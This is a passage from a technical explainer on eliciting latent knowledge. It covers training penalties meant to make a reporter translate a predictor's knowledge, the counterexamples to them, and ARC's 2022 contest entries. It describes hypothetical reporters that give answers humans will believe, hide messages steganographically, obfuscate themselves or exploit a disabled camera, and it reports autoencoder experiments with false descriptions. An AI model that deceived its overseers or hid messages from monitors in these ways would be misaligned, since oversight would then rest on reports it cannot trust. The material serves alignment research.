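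The narrowest definition requires the predictor to know that it knows. A person might believe that water is made of tiny demons and yet make predictions about water that all agree with chemistry. In one sense he knows the chemistry, but he isn't hiding it. If deception requires awareness of the truth, a method that reveals only what the predictor knows it knows could still prevent deception. It might also limit how hard the translation is to find and to run. The response did not offer a formal definition.

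The later response tried to set an upper limit on the program length and running time needed to answer a single question. To answer "Is the diamond in the vault?", a reporter could answer "Where is the diamond?" and "Where are the vault's walls?", then compare the two answers. It could break each of these questions down further until it reached facts that it could read directly from the predictor. The lengths and running times of the programs for all these steps give the limit. People might be able to break the question down themselves, and an inefficient breakdown would still give a valid but higher limit.

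This works for any finite list of questions, but no limit covers all questions, because someone can always ask a harder one. That may not matter much in practice, because the SmartVault's owner mostly wants to know whether the diamond is in the vault, and a few more questions might settle the doubtful cases.

In the same response, the critic disputed Christiano's view that a translator can't be arbitrarily complex compared with the predictor. Christiano counts the predictor as knowing only the facts it uses to improve its forecasts. The critic argued that the reporter must also do calculations with those facts, such as comparing the diamond's position with the walls, and that these can be arbitrarily long. He also thought Christiano's definition of knowledge excluded too much. Once the predictor has worked out that a screen will cover the camera, what happens behind the screen may make no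 difference to the footage, so the theft would not count as known.

Christiano's definition does exclude such a theft if nothing in the predictor's computation tracks the diamond after the screen goes up. But the reporter then has no information about the theft to translate, so no penalty could make it report the theft. The definition limits the computation that translation needs by leaving out facts that the predictor hasn't computed, and some of those facts may matter to the owner.

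The later response also argued that a limit on computation would not be enough to select the translator. Two predictors can make the same forecasts but have different latent knowledge, so a training procedure that treats them the same might produce a translator for one and a simulator for the other. On this argument, the procedure has to take the predictor into account, which rules out penalties based only on the reporter's structure. One reader objected that a translator made for one predictor would give incoherent answers if attached to another, and saw no reason why it would become a human simulator. The argument also leaves out the fact that the reporter trains on the predictor's latent states, so changing the predictor changes the inputs and therefore which reporters fit the labels.

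### Charging for the predictor's work

Christiano and colleagues' stronger version of the time penalty takes the predictor into account directly. The plain version lets the reporter read any part of the latent state without penalty, including the forecast of the footage. The predictor computes that forecast last, after working out what happens in the vault. A reporter that reads the forecast is probably reasoning from what the camera shows, whereas a translator can use values from earlier in the computation ("upstream").

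The stronger version lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's values to read, but charges it for all the computation needed to produce them. It is a little like attaching an answering head to every layer of a network and preferring the heads on earlier layers. The reporter must also pay for its own computation. Otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs, which are almost free, and redo everything else itself at no charge. If A is the set of values the reporter reads for a question, the penalty is

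R = (computation the predictor needs to produce A) + (computation the reporter does itself)

Christiano and colleagues average this over the questions. In their pseudocode, they get the same effect by no longer giving the reporter the latent state z. The predictor produces z one variable at a time, using the variables it already has and a fresh random number for each new one. The reporter receives the early footage, the actions and these random numbers, and has to recompute any variable it wants. A variable far down the chain depends on many others, so it takes longer to recompute, and the ordinary time penalty is larger for a reporter that uses it.

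To see how this could favour the translator, suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves. Much later, the screen rips and reveals an empty pedestal. The human labeller watches to the end, realises what happened and correctly answers that the diamond was gone.

In an invented example, suppose the predictor simulates events in order and uses one unit of computation per minute of footage. The theft happens in minute 5, the screen rips in minute 50, and the question is whether the diamond was in the room in minute 10. The translator needs the simulation only up to minute 10, so it uses about 10 units. The human simulator's answer depends on whether the footage will reveal the theft, so it needs the simulation up to minute 50 and uses about 50 units. Both reporters match the label, but the translator has the lower penalty.

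The translator's advantage depends on the predictor first computing what happens and then what the camera shows. A predictor might not work like this, although simulating events in order is a natural way to make forecasts.

### The robber who disables the camera first

A reporter that is penalised for every value it reads has an incentive to read as few as possible. It can read them gradually, starting with the earliest, and answer as soon as the expected gain in accuracy from reading more is too small to justify the added penalty. It can therefore lower its penalty by searching for an argument that the answer is already certain. This might be a rough simulation that is less accurate than the predictor's but much faster. If the penalty for reading the next value is very large, even a long search can be worthwhile, because a small chance of avoiding that penalty greatly reduces the average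 penalty.

The developers want the reporter to say "Yes, the diamond is in the room" only when it has found an argument that the diamond really is there. But it can often stop computing sooner if it also accepts an argument that the human will believe the diamond is there, and sooner still if it only has to establish that the human is unlikely to feel very sure the diamond is missing. In the training scenes, what humans believe is true, so these shortcuts don't lead to wrong answers. If one of them ever saves computation in training, the penalty rewards the reporter for using it.

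Suppose in one training scene a fault freezes the camera's picture in minute 2, and nobody goes near the diamond. The labeller doesn't notice the fault and correctly says the diamond was there in minute 10. A translator has to follow events until minute 10 to be sure. A reporter with the shortcut can stop at minute 2, because nothing in the footage after that can make the labeller doubt that the diamond is safe.

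Christiano and colleagues then imagine a robber who tampers with the camera so that it will keep showing a safe diamond whatever happens. He will steal the diamond only if he can leave no clue for a human viewer. When he tampers with the camera, he may or may not go on to steal the diamond, but it is already certain that the human won't believe he did. The reporter uses this argument to answer immediately that nobody stole the diamond.

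The SmartVault could also tamper in this way itself. It searches for actions that lead to good reports, and disabling the camera early may be the only kind of tampering that makes this reporter answer that the diamond is safe. The search would then favour the cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Developers could remove scenes like the one with the frozen picture from the training set, so that this shortcut no longer saves computation. But they would have to recognise every scene in which what the human will believe is determined before what is true, including scenes where the reason lies in parts of the predictor that they don't understand. The Alignment Research Center found nearly the same counterexample for contest entries that limited how many values a reporter could read but let it choose them as it went along. Determining what the human will believe sometimes takes fewer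 values than determining what is true.

### Extracting a translator from a bad reporter

The reporter that fails in the disabled-camera case is not a pure human simulator, because it still translates the predictor's early values in scenes where the shortcut doesn't apply. Its parameters must therefore contain the information that translation requires. The penalty has led training to produce a translator combined with a shortcut that sometimes gives wrong answers.

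Christiano and colleagues think penalising computation could be useful even if no penalty makes answering honestly the best policy. They would be happy to find a training objective for which translation is merely a useful tool, because they consider finding one the hardest part of the problem. The developers would then need a way to separate the translator from the shortcuts.

If the developers knew the shortcuts in advance, they could write them down and search for a translator that got a low penalty when combined with them. A human simulator would do worse in this search, assuming the best combination includes translation. After training, the developers could remove the shortcuts and use the translator alone. But they generally won't know the shortcuts, which depend on the predictor, the human's model and the data.

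For the general case, Christiano and colleagues turn to imitative generalisation, the search for a change to the human's model that lets humans make better predictions. More generally, the method searches for a guide g that helps humans to label data. If xᵢ is an item in the training set and yᵢ its label, the search maximises

log P(g) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, g)

P(g) is how plausible humans find the guide g, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, g) is how likely they would consider the correct label yᵢ for item xᵢ if they accepted g. The search covers far more guides than people could rate, so models learn to imitate human ratings. Humans then use the best guide to label new items, and another model learns to imitate those labels.

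For example, suppose that every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. An ordinary network might learn that a white lower half means "husky". The rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the photographs equally well, but humans find it much more plausible, so the search favours it. Humans then follow that rule to label photographs of huskies on grass. The title of Christiano's original proposal, *Learning the Prior*, reflects this aim of giving the system a human sense of which hypotheses are plausible. *Notes on Learning the Prior* says that more than a few details of the proposal still needed working out.

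To extract a translator, the developers would ask a human, helped by AI assistants, to answer the training questions while keeping the computation penalty as low as possible. They would search for the information that most helps the human do this. If translation is part of the best strategy, that information should include how to translate the predictor's values, along with any shortcuts that save time. The developers would then ask the same human to ignore the penalty and use the information to answer truthfully. The human could use the translation and leave out the shortcuts, whereas training a network only to lower its loss would not push it to leave them out.

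Christiano and colleagues put their chance of improving the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to contain a translator below 50 per cent. They are most hopeful about combining the two computation penalties with checks that a reporter's answers about different scenes are consistent, since a bad reporter might need a lot of computation to pass such checks. The whole plan is less likely to succeed than their estimate suggests, because it also requires extracting the translator.

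The extraction depends on imitative generalisation finding good strategies at least as well as gradient descent does. Human judgements of plausibility might help imitative generalisation do better. But it must store a strategy in a form that humans can use, which may take more computation than the forms available to gradient descent, which can use any form that lowers the loss.

A written guide could be too long for a person to read, and some knowledge may be very hard to put into words. One alternative is a neural network with notes that explain what its parts detect, so that humans can use a part without understanding every calculation in it. But a note could be wrong and still fit the training data. In the husky example, a part that detects snow would label the training photographs just as well if its note read "husky". Humans would have to notice that the part responds to the background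 rather than the dog.

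## Limiting what the reporter reads and rewarding what its answers convey

Penalties on complexity and computation both fail if the human simulator is shorter and faster than the direct translator. The two reporters might still differ in which parts of the predictor they read, or in how much their answers reveal about its latent state. Most ideas for measuring these differences come from the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest.

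Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry qualified for a prize if ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat it. The entry had to work in a world with nine unfavourable features at once, including those used in the counterexamples to the complexity and computation penalties. ARC also warned entrants to expect counterexamples in which the reporter does whatever minimises the loss, even if the developers intended something else.

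### Restricting the reporter's inputs

The stronger computation penalty is larger for values late in the predictor's computation, such as the footage that a human simulator needs. Several entrants proposed instead penalising the number of *activations* the reporter reads. Activations are the individual values that make up the latent state. If A is the set of activations the reporter reads for a question, the penalty R is the size of A, averaged over the training questions.

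Others proposed training a second model, a *reconstructor*, to predict parts of the observations from the same activations the reporter reads. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the reporter's penalty. A reporter that reads the footage is therefore penalised more than one that reads only the diamond's position, because the footage contains everything the reconstructor needs and the position contains very little of it.

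If the reporter can choose which activations to read as it goes along, both penalties fail when a robber disables the camera. One activation might record that the camera has started to show a recording of the safe diamond. That is enough for the reporter to predict what the human will believe, but not for the reconstructor to reproduce the footage. To find out whether the diamond is really there, the reporter might have to read activations that track the robber through the room, including the part of his route that the camera filmed, which would give the reconstructor more information about the footage.

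Developers could instead fix a small set of activations for each question in advance. This would suit the Game of Life predictor, where a question about an object at one place and time concerns only nearby cells. But a predictor might store its conclusions as a list of sentences in some internal language, adding a sentence each time it infers a fact. The diamond's location could be the twelfth sentence in one scene and the four-hundredth in another, so a reporter that could read only the twelfth usually couldn't answer. The reporter would have to search the list, which means choosing activations adaptively again.

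Another option is to train many reporters, each on a random subset of the activations, and hope that some subsets contain enough for translation but not for simulation. This fails if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation. As an invented example, suppose translation needs 10,000 particular activations, simulation needs ten others, and the developers train a thousand reporters. To expect one subset to contain all 10,000, they must keep each activation with a probability of about 0.9993. At that probability, a subset also contains all ten of the simulator's activations more than 99 per cent of the time. Dropping related activations together might improve the odds, but the Alignment Research Center thinks the same counterexamples would apply.

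### Compressing the latent state

Developers could train a *compressor*, a model that shrinks the latent state, instead of selecting activations. The compressed state should contain enough information to answer a large set of questions but not enough to reconstruct the footage. Developers could penalise its size in bits, or how well a second model can reconstruct the footage from it alone. A reporter that works from the compressed state would have only rough information about what the human sees, which should make her harder to simulate.

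However, the compressor can run the human simulator itself. It works out how a human would answer every question in the set, then stores the answers in a code that gives shorter strings to combinations humans consider more likely. A combination with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. If humans expect a certain combination in one scene out of eight, the code stores it in three bits, while a plain list of answers to twenty yes-or-no questions takes twenty. The compressed state reveals nothing about the footage beyond what follows from the answers, and it preserves all the human's mistakes.

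The Alignment Research Center argues that this state is much smaller than any that would help a reporter translate, because it omits everything that has no meaning for a human. A compressor could also do the translation itself and store the true answers. But on the training scenes, the true answers are the same as those a human would give and take the same number of bits, so the penalty does not favour storing the true ones.

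It isn't clear that a compressor could do all this with a realistic amount of computation. The simplest method goes through every possible world, and a hundred yes-or-no questions already allow about 10³⁰ combinations of answers. Direct translation might be the best feasible compression. ARC could defeat the proposal only by assuming that the ideal code can be approximated with little computation, so it awarded prizes for this approach. It expects a real compressor to translate in some places and imitate humans in others.

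### Rewarding answers that vary

Because a human simulator's answers depend only on the footage and actions, developers could reward a reporter for varying its answers when these stay the same. One way to write this penalty is

R = −H(a | x)

where H(a | x) is the entropy of the answer a given the footage and actions x, meaning the average number of bits it takes to record the answer for someone who already knows x. For the human simulator, this is zero. If the diamond is missing in one out of ten of the latent states that lead to some footage, the translator's answer has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

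A bad reporter can score better than that by using the latent state as a *random seed*, a number from which a program generates random-looking choices. The reporter estimates how likely a human would think each possible world is after seeing the footage. It then uses digits from the latent state to draw one of these worlds according to those probabilities, and answers as if that world were real. In the training scenes the human is confident, so nearly every draw gives an answer that matches the label. When the human would be undecided, the answer varies between latent states and can have a full bit of entropy, but it is unrelated to the diamond's predicted location.

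Reading a few digits adds almost nothing to the simulator's length or running time, so the counterexample needs only the assumption already listed, that simulation can be much shorter and faster than translation. This is why the best proposals of this kind received only honourable mentions.

One of them measured more precisely what the answers vary with. Its penalty uses the predictor's *posterior*, the probability distribution over everything it represents once it has taken the observations into account. The developers compute a gradient g, which describes how the reporter's answers change when the posterior changes slightly. They also compute how the predicted footage changes. They then remove from g every component that lies in a direction that affects the footage. If g′ is the part that remains, the penalty is

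R = ‖g‖ / ‖g′‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Suppose that the posterior can change in two directions and that only the first affects the footage. A reporter with g = (3, 4) has g′ = (0, 4) and a penalty of 5/4. A pure human simulator might have g = (5, 0), which leaves nothing after the projection and makes the penalty infinite.

The proposal argues that the random-seed counterexample doesn't apply, because the penalty depends on the whole posterior and not on a sample drawn from it. A simulator could still vary its answers with some irrelevant detail of the posterior, but this would move them away from the labels and increase the training loss.

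The increase can be tiny, though, because R measures only the ratio of two lengths. Suppose the simulator gives its answer a probability of 99.9 per cent in a training scene, so that the answer hardly responds even to the footage, and g = (0.0001, 0). Adding a slight dependence on a probability that doesn't affect the footage changes g to (0.0001, 0.0005). This shifts the answer's probability by at most 0.05 percentage points, but the penalty falls from infinity to about 1.02, just above its minimum of 1. The random-seed problem therefore remains with the projection, except that the irrelevant detail must come from the posterior.

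The authors themselves described another way the penalty could fail. A sophisticated predictor might represent what a human would think on seeing any given footage, separately from the values that generate the footage it predicts. A reporter could look up the belief that matches the predicted footage. Its answers would then depend largely on values that don't affect the footage, so it could have a low penalty while simulating a human.

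### Rewarding answers that help another model

Random answers vary, but they may be of little use to anyone. Many entrants therefore proposed training an *auxiliary model* that receives the reporter's answers and uses them for some other task, and rewarding the reporter when the auxiliary model does well. The most common task was to predict the predictor's activations. If z is the latent state, a the reporter's answers and B(a) the auxiliary model's prediction, the penalty could be the average of

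‖z − B(a)‖²

Other versions had the auxiliary model predict future observations, tamper with the vault's sensors, or defend them. The approach is most plausible when the auxiliary model has limited computation. A reporter that uses activations as a random seed may scramble them so thoroughly that the auxiliary model would take far too long to recover them from its answers, even if the answers contain the information in principle.

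The danger is *steganography*, hiding a message in something that looks innocent. If a reporter can phrase each answer in sixteen ways without changing its meaning, its choice of wording can convey four bits per answer, or 400 bits over a hundred answers. The auxiliary model trains on these answers, so it can learn the code.

Questions that the human can't check provide another channel. If the true answer to such a question is "No" nine times out of ten, it conveys about 0.47 bits on average. A reporter that ignores the question and uses "Yes" and "No" as a binary code can convey a full bit per answer. The reward is then higher for using the code than for answering truthfully. ARC thinks these channels are almost always available, and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that fail because of them.

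Some repairs make it harder for the reporter to send a hidden message. Developers can limit its choice of wording by allowing only a few possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No". They can also require its answers to be consistent with one another, so that it can't make up each one separately. To send a message, the reporter then has to find a complete account of events that seems plausible to a human and also produces answers that encode the message. This could take much more computation than inventing an arbitrary code.

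In the counterexample to these repairs, the reporter can find such accounts with little computation because the footage doesn't settle every fact. For example, the reporter can describe the far side of the moon in any way without contradicting what it has said about the vault. Developers could avoid obviously irrelevant questions, but in any scene where tampering is plausible, the footage also leaves many facts about the vault unsettled, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code. The Alignment Research Center considers it a substantial extra assumption that an efficient code of this kind exists, so it gave prizes to proposals that fail only in this case. This category had by far the most winners.

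If a human replaced the auxiliary model, she could not learn such an elaborate code, but she might not reward true answers either. Suppose she uses the reporter's answers to predict the rest of a video. The human simulator works out what the video will show and gives the answers she would believe after watching it. Those answers lead her to the right predictions because they describe a world that works as she expects. True answers that involve physics she doesn't understand could be less useful to her.

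### The knowledge bottleneck

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize for a version in which the predictor depends on the reporter's answers. Their model has two parts. The first, which acts as the reporter, receives the early footage and answers questions about it. The second has to predict the later footage using only the reporter's answers to its questions. Developers train the whole model to predict well, train the second part by reinforcement learning to choose useful questions, and train the reporter on human-labelled answers.

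Some of the training footage should be predictable only with an understanding that humans lack. A translator's answers would include as much of that understanding as human concepts can express, while a human simulator's answers would omit it, so the second part would make worse predictions from them. Honest answers would therefore reduce the prediction loss without a separate auxiliary task. The design also forces the model to use human concepts for its predictions, so there should be no non-human concepts left to translate.

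This may make the forecasts less accurate, since human concepts might not be the best ones for predicting footage. Krakovna and her co-authors replied that a high-level summary might be enough for good predictions. If it isn't, the design fails ARC's requirement that a solution require few more resources than training the untrustworthy system would.

They also identified a way round the bottleneck. The second part could ask "What was the input?" and do all the understanding itself, so the reporter could pass on the footage and answer every other question as a human would. To prevent this, they proposed penalising long or high-entropy answers and training another network to recognise questions and answers that don't look human, so that developers can penalise those too.

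These penalties rule out a crude transcript of the footage, but the second part could still ask thousands of short, ordinary questions about what the camera shows, and the reporter could answer each one truthfully. The penalties also don't prevent the more difficult form of steganography. Its messages consist of answers that a human would find plausible, so a network trained to recognise answers that don't look human has little to detect.

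A related proposal lets the predictor hand over part of its work to another AI that reasons with the human's model of the world. A human simulator would seem to gain nothing from this, since it has already done that reasoning, whereas an honest description of the scene might save computation. But the predictor could use the other AI for an unrelated calculation. For example, the predictor might describe an imaginary computer in the corner of the room whose output will determine what happens next. The other AI would then have to work out what the computer does, and the description would have almost nothing to do with the real room.

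### A reconstruction reward in practice

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models on an objective much like the auxiliary-model reward. One model receives a vector of activations from a target language model and describes it in words. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training minimises the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction, which doesn't require the description to be true or even readable.

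To keep the descriptions readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that the target model was processing. They also added a penalty to keep the describing model from drifting too far during reinforcement learning. In some early runs without the initial summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. With the summaries, the descriptions stayed readable, became more informative during training, and helped auditors find a hidden objective in a test model. They usually got the topic right, but many of their details were false. The researchers think enough further optimisation would probably lead to steganography, but they did not observe it in these runs.

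*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a follow-up experiment from summer 2026, tested whether the reward favours true descriptions. It used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, and replaced the initial summaries with false statements about the text. After reinforcement learning, the pair that started from false statements explained 68 per cent of the variance in the activations, while a pair that started from ordinary summaries explained 70 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 rated 0.7 per cent of the first pair's claims as plausible and 7.6 per cent of the second pair's. Training had reduced the second pair's share from 21 per cent.

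These results don't prove that the false claims contained a code. Even the false statements usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, and those words may have been enough for most of the reconstruction. The reconstructing model may also have learned which falsehoods go with which texts. The experiment used one small model and little data, and the much larger pair that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on Opus 4.6 produced a higher proportion of plausible claims. But the small pair shows that a reward for reconstruction can depend very little on whether the descriptions are true. Neither project trained a model on human answers to questions, so they provide evidence about hidden messages but not about whether such a reward would favour a translator over a human simulator.

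### Using the reporter to change the predictor

Abram Demski won a prize for a proposal that tests whether the reporter's answers correspond to the causes and effects in the predictor. In outline, the developers repeat these steps:

1. Take a scene from the data and ask the reporter questions about it.
2. Choose a question Q and a different answer A, such as "No" to "Is the diamond in the room?"
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's latent state that makes the reporter answer A.
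4. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on the changed values.
5. Ask the reporter a range of questions about the new state, and have a human judge whether the answers are plausible.

In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski adds that nobody should tell the reporter which change they have made, and that it must answer each question from the predictor's state alone. The human doesn't know what happens in the predictor, but she has some idea of what should follow from a theft, and can penalise a reporter whose story doesn't make sense.

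This gives her knowledge that a human simulator doesn't account for. Suppose she asks for a state in which someone has stolen the diamond but the footage looks the same. A simulator that later examines this state reports that the diamond is there. She knows that this is wrong because she specified the theft, and she would know it however complicated the scene was. Labellers of real scenes can't follow a sufficiently complicated plan.

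The test is easiest to run if each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables. But as with the list of sentences, a predictor may not store facts in fixed places. It is then unclear what counts as the smallest change that makes a given answer true.

A bad reporter can exploit this by treating one part of the latent state as a signal. As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates an ordinary human viewer. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter reads the alteration as a note, such as "suppose that the diamond is gone", and simulates a human who has seen the footage and accepts the note. Writing a short note changes the latent state much less than constructing a realistic theft, so step 3 selects the note. The reporter's answers are then exactly what the human expects.

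Demski had himself described a similar reporter, which writes notes to itself in one section of the predictor. He pointed out that it would look suspicious because it would read the same section for every question, and asked whether developers could penalise that. However, the reporter could vary the location or spread the note across the whole latent state.

Developers could also add random noise after each change to erase any notes. A note copied many times would survive, and noise might do more harm to a translator, which depends on the details of the state. Also penalising the number of changed values would discourage multiple copies. But if the predictor stores its facts in scattered places, a genuine intervention also has to change many values, possibly more than a note needs to survive the noise.

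Another fix is to have one reporter make the change and a different one answer the questions, so that the two don't share a code. If the second reporter then answers like an ordinary human simulator, the developers learn only that at least one of the two is bad. Penalising both could also lead them to develop a shared code.

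## Testing a reporter against other predictors

A direct translator works like a dictionary for one particular predictor. To decide whether the diamond is in the room, it might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If those variables stood for something else, its answers would be nonsense. A human simulator needs only the variables that hold the footage and the actions, so developers could replace the rest of the predictor and still get sensible answers from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a *specificity penalty*:

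R = log₂(number of predictors that the reporter works with)

They would use it alongside a penalty on complexity or computation. Roughly, a reporter works with a predictor if the reporter's answers look plausible to a human who sees the predicted footage.

### A dictionary that also describes the predictor

The logarithm gives the penalty a meaning in terms of description length. Suppose a reporter r works with K predictors. Someone who already has r needs log₂ K more bits to say which of the K is the real one, so

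D(r) + log₂ K = the bits needed to specify the reporter and the predictor together

A translator contains information about the predictor, which can make the second term smaller. For example, if a variable represents the diamond's position, it should rarely change unless somebody moves the diamond. The translator's parameters therefore both define the reporter and narrow down what the predictor can be.

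In an invented example, the shortest description of the predictor takes 1,000 million bits, the translator takes 200 million and the simulator takes 100 million. A plain complexity penalty favours the simulator because it is shorter. Now suppose that the translator shortens the description of the predictor by 150 million bits and the simulator doesn't shorten it at all. The total is then 200 + 850 = 1,050 million bits with the translator and 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 million with the simulator, so the combined penalty favours the translator. It does so whenever the translator saves more bits than the difference in length between the two reporters. At best, every bit of the translator helps to describe the predictor, and the total falls to 1,000 million.

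Christiano and colleagues say that specificity and complexity must have equal weight, though developers could adjust the weight of computation time. A reporter could contain an arbitrary test, such as whether one particular bit of the predictor is a 1, and give nonsense answers if the test fails. The test adds about one bit to the reporter and halves the number of predictors it works with. With equal weights, these two effects cancel and the reporter gains nothing. If specificity had more weight, a reporter could keep lowering its penalty by adding such tests. If it had less, a translator's specificity would offset only part of the penalty for its length.

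### Searching for an alternative predictor

Nobody can count all the predictors that work with a reporter. Christiano and colleagues instead measure how hard it is to find another one. Their algorithm first needs a way to test the reporter with any predictor that has parameters θ:

1. Take some early footage and a sequence of actions from the dataset.
2. Run the predictor to get a latent state z, and generate the later footage from z.
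3. Have a human pose a question about this footage.
4. Have the reporter answer the question from z.
5. Have the human judge the answer against the footage, giving a loss of zero to a good answer.

Let C(θ) be the average loss over many such questions. The later footage comes from the predictor under test and not from a real camera, so a predictor can pass without forecasting the real world well. The algorithm then defines

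L(θ) = C(θ) + ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters, standing in for complexity. Starting from the real predictor's parameters θ_P, gradient descent searches for parameters θ_A that make L as small as possible. If θ_R stands for the reporter's parameters, the penalty is

R = L(θ_P) − L(θ_A) + ‖θ_R‖²

The first two terms measure how much more complex the real predictor is than it needs to be to work with this reporter. This difference corresponds to the 150 million bits saved in the example. If the reporter is a human simulator, the alternative predictor only has to produce footage that makes sense to a human. The search can therefore discard most of what the real predictor knows, which makes L(θ_A) small and the penalty large. If the reporter is a translator, the alternative must keep the structures that the dictionary refers to, so L(θ_A) stays higher.

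Searching for a new alternative predictor at every training step would be far too slow, so developers would keep one and update it alongside the real predictor. Starting the search afresh each time could also let the reporter learn to lower its penalty by making simple alternatives too hard for gradient descent to find. Christiano and colleagues think a real algorithm would have to measure how much the reporter helps to describe each step of the predictor's training, instead of the finished predictor.

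The plausibility test is also too weak. The simplest predictor that passes it is certain that nothing interesting will happen, and almost any reporter could give plausible answers about its footage. To exclude this predictor, the test would have to check the probabilities that the predictor and reporter together assign to events, which is a form of consistency condition.

### A reporter that checks for its own predictor

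A human simulator can also become specific to one predictor. It memorises what that predictor looks like and compares this with the predictor it is given. If they match, it simulates a human as before, and otherwise it answers nonsense. This reporter works with only one predictor, so log₂ K is zero, the lowest possible value.

Before each answer, the reporter can compare one randomly chosen part of the predictor with its record of that part, which takes very little computation. If the predictor differs from the record anywhere, some answers will be nonsense. Christiano and colleagues point out that a few of these spot checks could make the reporter more sensitive to the predictor's details than a translator is. A specificity penalty combined only with a time penalty therefore fails whenever simulation is faster than translation.

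A complexity penalty counts the memorised record, but the record is short if the predictor is simple to describe. Like the Game of Life predictor, a simple predictor can still have an enormous number of variables if it reuses the same parameters. For example, a model of low-level physics applies the same laws to every atom. The table compares the original example with a predictor that takes only 1 million bits to describe but has so many variables that the translator still takes 200 million bits.

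| Predictor's own length (million bits) | Reporter | Reporter's length | Predictor's length given the reporter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Direct translator | 200 | 850 | 1,050 |
| 1,000 | Human simulator | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | Checking reporter | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| 1 | Direct translator | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | Human simulator | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | Checking reporter | 101 | 0 | 101 |

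A translator can't save more bits than the predictor's description contains. With the simple predictor, it can save at most 1 million bits, far too few to make up for being 100 million bits longer than the simulator.

A good predictor must be more complex than this. Besides the laws of physics, it needs to know which arrangements of atoms are likely at the start. Some of those arrangements are people, so this part of the predictor includes everything it knows about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this added complexity is enough to make the penalty work. Both reporters fully specify how the human answers questions, so the simulator helps to describe the people in the predictor as much as the translator does, but takes fewer bits. To make up the difference, the translator would have to help describe the rest of the predictor. They don't consider the matter completely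 settled, and they see significant promise in the specificity penalty when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they think is typical.

One proposal for simple predictors is to make the translator shorter too. Training would specify only part of the reporter, and a search would fill in the rest so that its answers fit what humans know. If the predictor represented the world as quarks, the specified part might contain only the information that a diamond is a rare, hard, sparkly arrangement of quarks found in the Earth's mantle. The search would look for an arrangement that fits this description. This could take fewer bits than a human simulator, which has to include everything a human believes about diamonds. But the specified part must also exclude human simulators from the search, since their answers would fit what humans know too. Training could look for a short way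 to exclude them, but nobody knows whether one exists.

### Hiding the simulator

Two entrants to the 2022 contest proposed fixing this by also penalising any reporter that developers could easily transform into one that works with many predictors. A checking reporter would no longer escape the penalty, because deleting its check leaves an ordinary human simulator, which works with many predictors.

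The Alignment Research Center responded with an *obfuscated simulator*, a checking reporter scrambled so that nobody can easily separate the check from the simulation. It gives the same answers as the unscrambled reporter, but turning it into a general simulator is as hard as learning one from scratch. Developers with a translator could likewise discard it and learn a simulator from scratch, so the amended penalty doesn't distinguish a translator from an obfuscated simulator. As an extreme example, the Center mentions indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling programs that many researchers think is possible. Developers could run a reporter scrambled this way but couldn't use it for anything else.

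The same reporter, an obfuscated simulator, defeats contest entries that look for a model of the human inside the reporter. One version trains an auxiliary model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, and penalises the reporter if this model succeeds. Another measures how much developers would have to alter the reporter before it predicted human behaviour well. To distinguish predicting the human from reporting well, these entries could use questions she is unsure about, or her estimates of her own uncertainty. The obfuscated simulator contains a model of the human, but not in a form that would help the auxiliary model or the altered reporter predict her behaviour.

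This assumes that scrambling adds little to the simulator's length and running time. The Alignment Research Center argues that obfuscation simpler than the cryptographic kind would be enough, and that if simulation is much shorter and faster than translation, scrambling could add some length and running time without removing the simulator's advantage. It doesn't show that gradient descent would find a scrambled simulator, although the amended penalty would favour one over an unscrambled simulator.

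### The two-headed model

Christiano proposed an earlier form of the idea in 2021, before the longer report, for reporters that reuse the predictor's model of people. In his example, a world model takes a trillion bits. An output head that answers honestly takes another 10,000 bits because it must translate between the world model and ordinary language. A head that predicts what a human would say takes only another 1,000, so a simplicity penalty favours it.

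Christiano's model has both heads, and training chooses its parameters in two stages. The first stage specifies the heads and half of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions. The second fills in the rest of the world model, on condition that the two heads agree on the training set. Most possible humans would not use language as the honest head does. If only one in 2 to the power of 10,000 would, the condition saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

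(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This equals the description length of a model with only the human-predicting head. The honest head saves as many bits as it adds because it shortens the description of people, much as a dictionary can make up for its own length by shortening the description of the predictor. Christiano did not expect more than a tie, because the second stage could always make the two heads agree by copying one into the other, which takes no more bits than the head itself.

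To break the tie, Christiano would add questions that ordinary labellers get wrong and labellers with AI assistance get right. The heads would still have to agree only on questions that both groups get right. A head that predicts ordinary labellers would no longer fit all the data, and he supposes that a head predicting the assisted labellers takes 2,000 bits. The smallest model with such a head then needs N + 2,000 bits, while the honest head paired with a predictor of ordinary labellers still needs N + 1,000. He called the assumptions behind this comparison "somewhat-heroic".

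Evan Hubinger, who worked on the idea with Christiano, examined it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). He first asked whether the honest head needs any help. In some cases, it might be enough for the head to reuse what the world model already contains about human language. But if the world model represents people as collections of neurons, their language is hard to extract. If it instead represents their reasoning directly, a head that copies their use of language may also copy their mistakes.

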